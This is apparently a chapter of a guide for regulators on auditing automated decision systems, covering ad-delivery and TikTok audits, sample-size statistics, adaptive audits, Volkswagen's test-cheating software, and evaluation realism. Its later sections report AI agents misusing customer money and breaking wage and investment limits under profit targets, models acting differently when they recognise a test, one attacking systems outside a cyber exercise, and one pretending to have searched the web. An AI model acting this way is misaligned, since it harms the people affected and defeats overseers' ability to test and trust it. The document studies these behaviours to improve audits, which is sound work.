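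Without the system, variance by race exceeded 10 per cent in all 18 pairs. With it, variance fell below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. But the ads reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02 per cent. In four of the six pairs examined more closely, the system partly equalised access by reducing the number of people in both groups who saw the ad.

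The settlement's measure is itself a proxy, and Imana and colleagues describe ways to satisfy it without helping people. An ad that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman counts as perfectly balanced. The measure also gives small and large ads equal weight. For race, 81 per cent of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions must have a variance of no more than 10 per cent. Meta could in theory meet that target without balancing the largest 19 per cent of ads. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19 per cent accounted for 78.9 per cent of all impressions. The researchers do not report that Meta has done this.

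They also checked Meta's voluntary extension of the system to job and credit ads. They ran the hair-product ad under different labels, three times each:

| How the researchers labelled the ad | Share of its audience that was Black |
|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| No special label | 60–65% |

In this small test, job ads got much less of the treatment that housing ads got, though anyone relying on Meta's announcement might have assumed the two were now treated the same.

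The settlement's official reviewer could not have found the higher costs, because it runs no test ads and receives no cost data. It recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies. In the outside test, the researchers showed the two copies of each ad to different people so that the copies would not bid against each other, but the copies may then have faced different competition from other advertisers. The researchers repeated each experiment on three audiences to reduce this problem.

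### Test accounts with a history

An advertiser chooses an ad and sees who receives it, but a tester who wants to know what a particular kind of person receives needs an account that behaves like that person for long enough to influence the system. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) used such accounts in *The DSA's Blind Spot* to test how TikTok advertises to minors. The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling. It defines an ad as something the platform is paid to promote, so it does not cover a video by an influencer whom a cosmetics company pays directly. The platform still gains if such a video keeps a teenager watching, so the researchers expected its interests to diverge from the law's purpose in these cases.

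The researchers set up pairs of automated accounts with the same gender, German location and topic of interest, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Each account first spent a day searching for its topic and watching, liking and bookmarking matching videos. Then each pair used TikTok in parallel for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, still engaging with videos on their topic and skipping the rest. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its feeds filled up with AI-generated satire and other videos that were hard to classify. The remaining six accounts saw 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising of some kind.

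For each account, the researchers calculated a "profiling effect":

profiling effect = share of its ads that match its interest − share of ads on that topic shown to other accounts of the same age group

For example, a 17-year-old's fitness account was shown 45 promotional videos from influencers and brands, and 40 of them (88.9 per cent) were about fitness. The two other minors' accounts were shown 192 such videos, of which only 5.2 per cent were about fitness, so the profiling effect was about 84 percentage points.

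| Account | Ads that TikTok was paid to show | Influencer and brand promotion | Profiling effect for that promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, age 16 | 21 | 148 | 86 points |
| Beauty, age 21 | 6 | 240 | 60 points |
| Fitness, age 17 | 0 | 45 | 84 points |
| Fitness, age 20 | 301 | 233 | 67 points |
| Gaming, age 16 | 7 | 44 | 93 points |
| Gaming, age 21 | 208 | 93 | 87 points |

For the ads that TikTok was paid to show, the effect among adults was only 10 to 16 points. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the letter of the law, because minors saw few paid ads and these showed no consistent sign of profiling. The finding that minors saw few paid ads is well supported, but the three minors' accounts were shown only 28 between them, too few to say much about profiling. Most of the promotion that minors saw carried no label. The researchers used an AI model to identify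 this unlabeled promotion, and two people who checked 113 of the videos agreed with the model's classification about nine times in ten.

The large effects for influencer promotion could arise even if TikTok's system doesn't have an objective of favoring promotional videos. The accounts liked everything on their topic, so TikTok probably showed them more of it, and many beauty videos promote a product. A comparison with ordinary videos would help identify the cause. If those matched the account's interest just as often, the effects would come from the general objective of keeping people watching. The teenager sees the same promotion under either objective.

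A housing regulator could also need test accounts with a history. Appeals take up staff time, so an office that wants to save time benefits if people who appeal give up their claims. To check whether the system penalizes people for appealing, the regulator could create two claimants with identical incomes, have one appeal an early decision, and have both renew their claims six months later. A single application from each would not reveal such a penalty.

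### AI agents with a target to meet

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as placing trades or setting wages. Its operator can give it an objective in ordinary words, and a tester can change those words much more easily than they can retrain a scoring model.

In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti, Camassa and three colleagues at the Bank of Italy, writing in a personal capacity, tested how language models handle a conflict between profit and duty. They based their scenario on FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Each of twelve models played the chief executive of a trading firm that held its customers' money. The instructions told the model to maximise the firm's revenue, but allowed it to use this money only for customers' orders. The head of the firm's trading division then asked for customers' money to trade with, hoping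 to earn enough to repay a loan due the next day. Without the money, the firm would close. The model could refuse, send half or send everything, and the researchers counted both kinds of payment as misuse.

They ran this basic version 500 times per model. OpenAI's o1-preview misused the money in 10 per cent of runs, gpt-4-turbo in 41 per cent and gpt-4o-mini in 47 per cent. The other nine models did so in at least 75 per cent of runs, and gpt-4o did so almost every time.

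The researchers then varied seven circumstances, such as the expected profit, the chief executive's attitude to risk and the strength of regulation. Each had a neutral setting, one meant to encourage misuse and one meant to discourage it. That gives 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and they ran each of them 25 times per model. To separate the effects, they fitted a logistic regression for each model:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + the sum over the seven circumstances of (βᵢ₊xᵢ₊ + βᵢ₋xᵢ₋)

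Here p is the probability of misuse. Each x is 1 if a circumstance has a particular setting, encouraging (+) or discouraging (−), and 0 otherwise, and its β measures how strongly that setting changes the odds. Misuse was less likely when the expected profit was low, even though the customers' rights were the same in every combination. Expected profit and attitude to risk had the largest effects in most models. Mentioning possible internal audits reduced misuse only in o1-preview, and o3-mini misused the money more often when audits were likely. The researchers suspect that most models took the audits to be about lost profits rather than misconduct.

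Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models on 828 cases in areas such as investment, lending and pay. The models broke a rule in 8.5 per cent (GLM-5) to 40.6 per cent of their actions, and GPT-5.4 did so in 10.7 per cent. In some cases a user asked for the violation, while in others the model had only a performance target. All eight models kept to the legal limit on an investment when a user openly asked them to exceed it, but two exceeded it more than 90 per cent of the time when they had only a target for returns. A tester who sent only improper requests would have missed these violations.

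Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 consecutive periods and made the target harder every 10 periods. In a matched control run, the target stayed at its first level.

| | Wage-setting agent | Investment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | Minimum wage of 2,320 yuan | Maximum share in one high-risk asset |
| Periods 1–10 | No violations | No violations |
| Periods 11–20 | No violations | 87.5% of decisions on average |
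| Periods 21–30 | 43.8% of decisions on average | 84% of decisions on average |
| Control with a fixed target | No violations | No violations |

The wage-setting agents began to break the law only in the last ten periods, when the pay target dropped to 2,200 yuan, below the minimum wage. Three models, including GPT-5.4, never paid less than the minimum. But GPT-5.4 exceeded the investment limit in every decision from period 11 onwards, so compliance with one rule did not reliably predict compliance with another. Since the control runs differed only in the target, Ling and colleagues could attribute the violations to the target with some confidence.

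In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026), eight models read reports of possible safety problems at an invented manufacturer, such as a rise in workplace incidents that a company expert had played down. Some prompts included an extra paragraph that made profitability the primary objective. Across 3,600 trials, this paragraph raised the share of judgments that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and lowered the share that recommended informing the board from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent. It had little effect on three of the models.

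A follow-up with four models tested other objectives. Telling the models to "maximize efficiency" increased dismissals by 9.7 points, while an equally forceful instruction to pursue safety made almost no difference. A housing office might give an AI agent a goal like efficiency without much thought. To repeat this experiment on the office's own agent, a regulator would need a test account that lets it edit the agent's instructions, because a covert applicant cannot change them.

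The regulator should also ask which targets the office plans to set, and test the agent at the hardest one. A limit of 20 minutes of staff time per claim may be easy to meet in a quiet month but impossible in January with a backlog of complicated claims. In the investment runs, seven of the eight models went from no violations to a violation rate of at least 90 per cent as soon as the target could no longer be met lawfully, so an inspector who waited for a gradual rise in errors would have had no warning.

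## How many test cases are enough

A regulator that wants to estimate how often a system makes wrong decisions needs test cases drawn at random from realistic use. If it only wants to know whether the system can make a certain kind of wrong decision, it can choose cases where it expects trouble, and one clear failure may be enough.

US housing investigators have long tested for discrimination by sending two people with equivalent finances, who differ in race for example, to ask about the same home. *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014), from the federal housing department (HUD), explains that an enforcement group can adapt such tests to a single complaint, while a researcher who wants a national rate of discrimination needs a representative sample and a strict script. HUD ran 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas for its 2012 national study.

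### When every case passes

Suppose the regulator draws n claims at random from those the housing office receives, and the system decides all of them correctly. The true failure rate p could still be above zero. The chance that n random claims in a row go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The regulator looks for the failure rate at which such a clean run would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

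At any higher failure rate, the sample would have contained at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. The regulator can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below this value. Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Failure rate the regulator wants to rule out | Random cases it needs, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
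| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

Factories use the same formula to decide how many items to inspect, and Jose (2023) gives the 59-item case as a standard example. Doctors use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe after a short run of operations without complications.

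The regulator has to set the number of cases and the number of permitted failures in advance. If it wants to allow one failure and still rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, it needs 473 cases. If it plans for 299 cases with no failures permitted, sees one and keeps adding cases until the result looks acceptable, it can no longer claim that confidence.

A regulator that expects failures and wants to measure their rate to within a margin m needs about

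n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

If the failure rate is near 10 per cent, a regulator needs 865 random claims to estimate it with a margin of error of two percentage points, and 3,458 for a margin of one. Halving the margin takes four times as many claims, and somebody has to work out the correct decision for each one.

### Why hand-picked cases do not fit the formula

The formula holds only if the cases are a random sample of the population whose failure rate the regulator wants to know. Suppose 5 per cent of valid claims come from shift workers, and the system wrongly rejects all of these and gets everything else right. Its true failure rate on valid claims is then 5 per cent. A tester who writes 299 valid claims from tenants on fixed salaries will see no failures and might report a rate below 1 per cent, while one who writes only shift workers' claims will see a rate of 100 per cent.

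The cases also have to be independent. If the tester submits one claim under 299 names, she learns a lot about how the system treats names but little else. Generating claims at random with a program doesn't solve this problem either, because the bound then applies to the claims the program writes, not to those tenants send in.

Even a random sample of 299 claims would include only about 15 from shift workers. If the system decides all 15 correctly, the formula shows only that the system's failure rate for shift workers is below 18 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the regulator needs 299 random claims from shift workers alone.

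GAO's covert tests of HealthCare.gov show how easily readers can mistake a search for failures for an estimate of how often they occur. In September 2025, 18 of GAO's 20 invented applicants still had insurance, which proved that the controls could fail. Bagdoyan described the tests as illustrative and warned that the results do not generalise to real enrollees. The House Ways and Means Committee's *New Watchdog Report Confirms Significant Structural Failures Enabling Widespread Obamacare Fraud* (2026) reported the result as a percentage, stating that 90 per cent of fake applicants kept their coverage in 2025.

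The arithmetic is correct. If GAO had drawn its 20 applicants at random from all fake applications, the 95 per cent range around the 90 per cent figure would run from 68 to 99 per cent. But GAO's investigators invented the applicants, so the result depended on which weaknesses they chose to try and how good their counterfeits were. Even a reliable 90 per cent would be the share of fake applications that succeed, not the share of enrollees who are fake, which also depends on how many people submit fake applications. If one application in 1,000 were fake and 90 per cent of those succeeded, fewer than one enrollee in 1,000 would be fake.

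### Two hundred matched pairs

Suppose the regulator writes 200 matched pairs of valid housing claims. In each pair, one claim would take a caseworker ten minutes to check and the other would take an hour.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| System rejects only the slow claim | 24 |
| System rejects only the quick claim | 8 |
| System makes the same decision on both | 168 |

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 32 pairs with different decisions. If the time a claim takes to check made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the regulator would expect about 16 of each. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is

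(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (24 − 8)² ÷ (24 + 8) = 8.0

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in about 5 per cent of tests, and a value of 8.0 or more in about 0.5 per cent. The regulator therefore has good evidence that the slow claims in its test fared worse for some reason other than chance.

The size of the effect is less certain. The system rejected only the slow claim in 12 per cent of pairs and only the quick claim in 4 per cent, a gap of 8 percentage points with a 95 per cent range of about 2.6 to 13.4. Housing researchers would call the 12 per cent the "gross" measure and the 8-point gap the "net" measure. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In a HUD study of email inquiries about rentals, landlords favoured heterosexual couples over gay couples in 15.9 per cent of tests and over lesbian couples in 15.6 per cent, but the net difference was statistically significant only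 for gay couples.

Researchers subtract the reverse cases because they treat these cases as a measure of random differences. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* points out that the net measure is too small if some reverse cases are systematic, for instance because agents steer white homeseekers away from particular homes. The regulator can measure the random differences directly by adding a third claim to each pair that is as quick to check as the first but has a different name and address. *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* describes the same idea for in-person visits, using three testers, two of whom are the same race.

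The statistic of 8.0 does not measure how many errors the system made. All 400 claims were valid, so the eight rejections of quick claims are errors too, and the 168 pairs with matching decisions may include more, where the system rejected both claimants. The test also does not show that checking time caused the gap, since the slow claims may also have had more employers or more pages. Because the regulator wrote the pairs, the 12 per cent figure does not estimate the share of real claimants who lose out.

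Sometimes one pair of test cases is enough. If the software always gives the same answer to the same input, and two claims differ in only one feature, a different decision proves that the feature affected the outcome. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses this method to check job applicants one at a time, with two queries per decision. The method can miss bias that works through features the auditor didn't change. Testing more pairs can help show whether the feature usually hurts claimants or sometimes helps them.

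The regulator can estimate in advance how many pairs it needs. Let d be the share of pairs in which it expects different decisions and g the net gap it wants to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent level, it needs about

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² ÷ g²

With d = 0.16 and g = 0.08, as in the example, the regulator needs 194 pairs. To detect a gap half as large with the same d, it would need about 780.

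### Forty comparisons and two false alarms

At a 5 per cent significance level, a regulator accepts a false alarm in one of every 20 comparisons where no difference exists. If it compares 40 subgroups, by age, nationality, district and so on, and the system treats them all alike, it should still expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 significant results. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent. A vendor could fairly object to a report that mentioned only the significant results and left out the other comparisons.

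The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. With 40 comparisons, each result needs a p-value no higher than 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125. The matched-pair result above, at about 0.005, would fail this test if it were the most striking of 40 comparisons. It counts as strong evidence only if the regulator decided beforehand to compare quick and slow claims.

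Bonferroni makes real differences easy to miss, so researchers often use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results. The tester ranks the p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no difference) and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/40, the next with 0.05 × 2/40, and so on. She reports every result up to the last one at or below its threshold. If the three smallest are 0.0004, 0.002 and 0.003 and the rest are large, she reports all three, whereas under Bonferroni she would report only the first. She can then check them on new cases.

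The same problem arises when a regulator compares companies. *Uncertainty in Compound Decisions* (2026) considers a regulator that must choose which of 108 US firms to audit for hiring discrimination, based on how often each called back applicants with distinctively white and Black names. An earlier analysis of these data, which allowed for multiple testing, had identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, with at least 95 per cent certainty. But a regulator with few inspectors also cares how much each firm discriminates, because a larger gap better justifies the cost of an audit. A method that accounts for the size of the gap selected 35 firms, but only 17 of them could confidently be said to belong in the best possible selection.

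### Stopping when the answer is clear

Testing a fixed number of cases can waste effort if the result is already clear after 50. But a tester who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they look significant will raise too many false alarms. Ten evenly spaced checks, each at the 5 per cent significance level, raise the overall false-alarm rate to about 19 per cent.

A sequential test has a stopping rule designed for repeated checks. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, developed one for a regulator that tolerates a gap of up to δ between two groups' approval rates. After each answer, the auditor calculates

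Λ = ln(L₁ ÷ L₀)

L₁ is the probability of the results so far under the best-fitting pair of approval rates that breaks the limit, and L₀ is their probability under the best-fitting pair that respects it. The auditor reports a violation if Λ rises above an upper boundary and compliance if it falls below a lower one. Otherwise, she keeps submitting cases until Λ crosses a boundary or her budget runs out.

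Suppose approval rates for quick and slow claims may differ by at most 5 percentage points, and the system has approved 80 of 100 quick claims and 60 of 100 slow ones. These results are about 15 times as likely under the best-fitting approval rates that break the limit as under the best-fitting rates that comply with it. With 16 of 20 and 12 of 20, the percentages are the same but the ratio is below 2, so the auditor should test more cases.

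In experiments on standard datasets, Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that audits often ended without an answer when the system's true gap was close to the limit. Access to the system's scores as well as its decisions could greatly reduce the number of queries, but often helped little in these close cases. Audits that considered only people who deserved a positive decision needed more cases, partly because there were fewer such people to draw from. The researchers present the boundaries as practical settings and do not claim exact error rates for them. A regulator using this method would have to decide beforehand what to do if the result is inconclusive.

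### Letting each answer choose the next case

The regulator can save more queries by using each answer to choose the next case. Suppose it suspects that the system applies a lower income limit to shift workers than the legal €1,400. The regulator first submits a claim with uneven pay averaging €700. If the system approves it, the next claim averages €1,050; if the system rejects it, the next averages €350. Each answer halves the range, so after seven claims the regulator knows the hidden limit to within about €11. It can then look up how many real shift workers have incomes between that limit and €1,400 to estimate how many people the system wrongly rejects.

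The search only works if there is a single limit. If the system rejects shift workers who earn between €500 and €600 and approves all the others, the search would miss them.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) gives a general method for choosing test cases one at a time. The auditor starts with a set of models that the company might be using, such as all scoring rules of a certain form. Each answer eliminates the models that would have answered differently. The auditor chooses each test case to minimize the number of further queries needed in the worst case, and stops once all the remaining models imply nearly the same gap between groups. Random sampling needs on the order of 1 ÷ ε² queries to measure the gap to within ε, or about 10,000 for one percentage point. For some simple kinds of model, a well-chosen sequence needs far fewer. The best sequence usually takes too much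 computation to find, so Yan and Zhang also designed a more practical approximation.

Nobody can list every model that a large AI company might have built, so *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) uses two small stand-in models that both roughly reproduce the system's answers so far. One is trained to have the largest gap between groups consistent with those answers, and the other the smallest. The auditor then submits the cases on which the two models disagree most, which narrows the range between the two gaps.

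Researchers tested the method on a hate-speech detector they had deliberately biased and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's occupations from short biographies. They measured the gap between groups in how reliably each system ranked correct examples above incorrect ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System and target accuracy | Queries with adaptive search | Queries with stratified random sampling |
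|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector, within 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector, within 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, within 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, within 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row is the most favourable result, and it is imprecise because the 95 per cent interval for random sampling ran from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. On GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model the researchers had not altered, the savings were smaller, and adaptive search did worse than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries. The range from adaptive search also contained the true gap less often, because the stand-ins were so different from the model they imitated. Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the range in such cases as a working guide rather than a guarantee.

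Adaptive search needs considerable computing power and correct answers for the pool of cases, so it suits an auditor who has to pay for each query or faces a strict limit on queries. The auditor can't report the share of failures among the chosen cases as the system's failure rate, because she chose them for the information they would give.

### AI agents that run the test accounts

Someone has to operate a test account for days to give it a history. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used a language model to do this. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political attitudes, and planned 80 accounts on the social network X for each. For every post an account received, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose the persona's response, which could be to like the post, follow its author,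 read the replies or ignore it.

Within each persona, 20 accounts kept the original profile, and three other groups of 20 each gave X a different location, age or gender. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same, so any systematic difference in what X showed these groups should come from the changed profile. The accounts browsed for about ten minutes at a time, eight times a day, from 5 to 28 November 2024. They split their time between the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects, and the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

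| Type of post | Change in its share from "Following" to "For You", left-leaning personas | Same, right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarising | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |

The changed profiles had much less consistent effects. The researchers estimated 18 effects averaged over all personas, one for each of three profile changes on each of six types of post. Two were significant at the 5 per cent level, about one more than chance would produce, and neither remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. When the researchers tested each persona separately, 26 of the 252 comparisons were significant, about twice the 13 that chance would produce.

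Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responded to the same change differently for different personas, so the effects cancelled out in the average. Joint tests of all the persona-level effects support this for each of the six types of post, but the researchers call this part exploratory. The 252 comparisons are also not independent, because the three changed groups in each persona share one comparison group of 20 baseline accounts. An unusual set of baseline accounts could therefore cause several false alarms at once.

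Many accounts failed X's verification, and only 826 of the planned 1,120 ran, leaving about 15 per group instead of 20. The accounts were active for 13 days on average. The study has 9,733 account-days of data, but days from the same account resemble each other, so the researchers adjusted their margins of error. For one persona, the original and changed locations were both in California. The researchers disguised locations only by state, so X may not have detected any change.

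GPT-4o also behaved unusually for a user, opening the replies to 57 per cent of posts and following an author only 13 times in more than 243,000 decisions. The differences between the two feeds may depend on this behaviour. Comparisons within a persona are less affected, because every account had the same habits. Other AI models labelled the posts, and the researchers checked the labels for political and polarising content against only 200 posts they had labelled by hand. All the accounts were new, and the test took place around a presidential election.

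A housing regulator could use similar agents to play claimants who answer the office's letters and renew their claims, but it should plan for some accounts to drop out. If 74 per cent of accounts remain active, as on X, and a matched pair is usable only if both claimants remain, the regulator would need to start with about 370 pairs to finish with 200.

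## When a system behaves differently under test

A test predicts how a system will treat real people only if the system handles test cases the way it handles real ones. Suppose the housing regulator submits its 200 matched pairs through a test account and the software approves every claim. The software could still be rejecting shift workers who apply through the public website, for three different reasons.

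| Why the results differ | Does anything have to recognise the test? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor picks out the regulator's claims and handles them separately | Yes, the vendor or its software | The same claims, sent through the public website |
| The vendor tuned the system on claims from earlier tests | No | New claims of the same kind |
| An AI model infers from a claim's content that it is part of a test | Yes, the model itself | Real claims, replayed |

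### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The best-known case of test detection is Volkswagen's diesel cars, sold in the US from 2008. Their engine software detected when a car was undergoing the official laboratory test, ran the pollution controls fully during the test, and cut them back on the road. Regulators approved the cars for years based on the laboratory results.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, mostly in California. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work in the hope of showing that American diesels ran cleaner than European ones. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator. On the road,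 the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so neither the equipment nor the roads could easily explain the Volkswagens' results.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and still found high emissions. The regulator and the federal environment agency then withheld approval of the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained the difference. The company admitted the deception in September 2015 and said about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software used for it.

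The university's researchers never saw the software and did not need to suspect it. They measured the same cars in the laboratory and in ordinary use, and found a large gap between the results. The housing regulator can make the same comparison by sending some claims through its test account and very similar ones covertly through the website. Results from ordinary use vary more, because traffic, hills and weather change from one drive to the next. The EU kept its laboratory test and, from 2017, added a road test for new car models.

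### Vendors that know the questions

A company can also improve only what a regulator looks at. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library. Japanese regulators were searching the library for scam ads, and Meta kept track of the keywords and celebrity names they used. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads that came up. Those ads were really gone, but Meta had avoided the cost of checking ads systematically, and the regulators saw a cleaner platform than its users did.

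A vendor can tune its system to a known test without watching the regulator. If it has kept last year's test claims, it can add them, with the correct answers, to its training data. The system will then pass the same claims this year, even if the regulator submits them covertly, but may still reject claims from other shift workers. An engineer who fixes each reported error one by one will produce much the same result without intending to deceive anyone.

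The choice of test conditions can raise a score too. AI developers use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running an evaluation under different conditions to get the best result, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI noted in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the scores were the maximum at any level of effort, meaning how much the model reasons before it answers. A customer who runs the model at a cheaper setting may get worse results, so a regulator should test at the settings the deployer uses.

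### AI models that recognise a test

An ordinary scoring formula gives the same result for the same numbers, whoever sends them, but a language model reads the whole case and may infer from its content that it is being tested, even if nobody at the vendor arranged this. This matters for the housing office only if it uses such a model, for instance as an agent that reads claimants' letters and recommends a decision.

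Developers measure this "evaluation awareness" and report it in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's card for the earlier model includes results from Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, which found that the model's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo, which also had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

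A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written reasoning reveals only part of the problem. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, that the model could often do this. For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made in 43 per cent of automated audit transcripts, compared with 36, 35 and 32 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the Mythos card barely estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot correct the other results for it.

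In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, which the model took in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but a fivefold difference from one sentence is large enough to matter to regulators.

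A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. OpenAI notes that a model may be careless because it believes it is in a toy environment. The UK's AI Security Institute faced this difficulty when it tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The model attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the attacks would be weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems. The Institute warns against taking much comfort from this possibility, because in past security incidents other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before overstepping their limits.

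When a model detects that it is being tested, OpenAI suggests that developers can treat the test like a contaminated one, meaning one that was in the model's training data. For a regulator, this means disregarding any passes but still investigating failures.

### Replaying and continuing real cases

The obvious safeguard is to submit cases that look exactly like real ones, which requires the tester to know what real cases look like. Most writers of tests for AI models have evidently not made their tests realistic enough. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and judge whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations.

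The researchers then made tests from real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had the model write the next reply. The model classified only 5.1 per cent of these replays as tests, about the same rate as for real use.

Developers can also use replays to forecast how a new model will behave after release, and later check the forecast. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparisons, compared with 7 of 13 for a conventional set of difficult prompts. But some forecasts were far off. In their largest miss for GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. The real rate was 35.2. They attribute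 most of their large errors to differences between the replay environment and the live service. On average across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators rarely have the users' conversations they need, because these are private. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection from 2023 and 2024 instead, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A benefits regulator may be in a better position than most outside evaluators, since it can often demand past claims from the office.

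To test a particular situation, a tester can start from a real case and invent the rest. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, did this with recorded sessions in which people worked with an AI coding agent. They cut each session partway through. A second AI model, the auditor, then played the user for up to three more exchanges and steered the session towards a chosen situation, such as a file that the agent had no permission to edit. The researchers ran 900 audits, one for each combination of 100 sessions, three situations and three models, and judged only what the agent did after the cut.

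To measure realism, they showed an AI judge one of their transcripts next to a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the judge cannot tell them apart, each should win about half the time. The continued sessions won 42 per cent of these comparisons and the original real sessions 43 per cent, while scenarios the auditor made up from scratch won 29 per cent. These rates come from 90 audits based on only ten sessions. A scan of all 900 audits flagged five in which the agent seemed unsure whether it was in a test, and none in which it said outright that it was.

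*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make invented scenarios more realistic without using real material. The auditor drafted several versions of each message, a copy of the tested model criticised whatever looked artificial, and the auditor continued with the most convincing version.

| Tested model | Comparisons won by the ordinary test | Comparisons won after revision |
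|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The tested model was also the judge here, so these rates are not directly comparable with Lim and Neo's, but all four are still far below 50 per cent. The revisions also tended to move the conversation away from what the auditor wanted to test. This happened most with GPT-5.5, whose criticism reflected the purpose of the test only 9 per cent of the time. A housing tester who keeps adding believable detail to a claim could end up with one that is no longer mainly about uneven pay.

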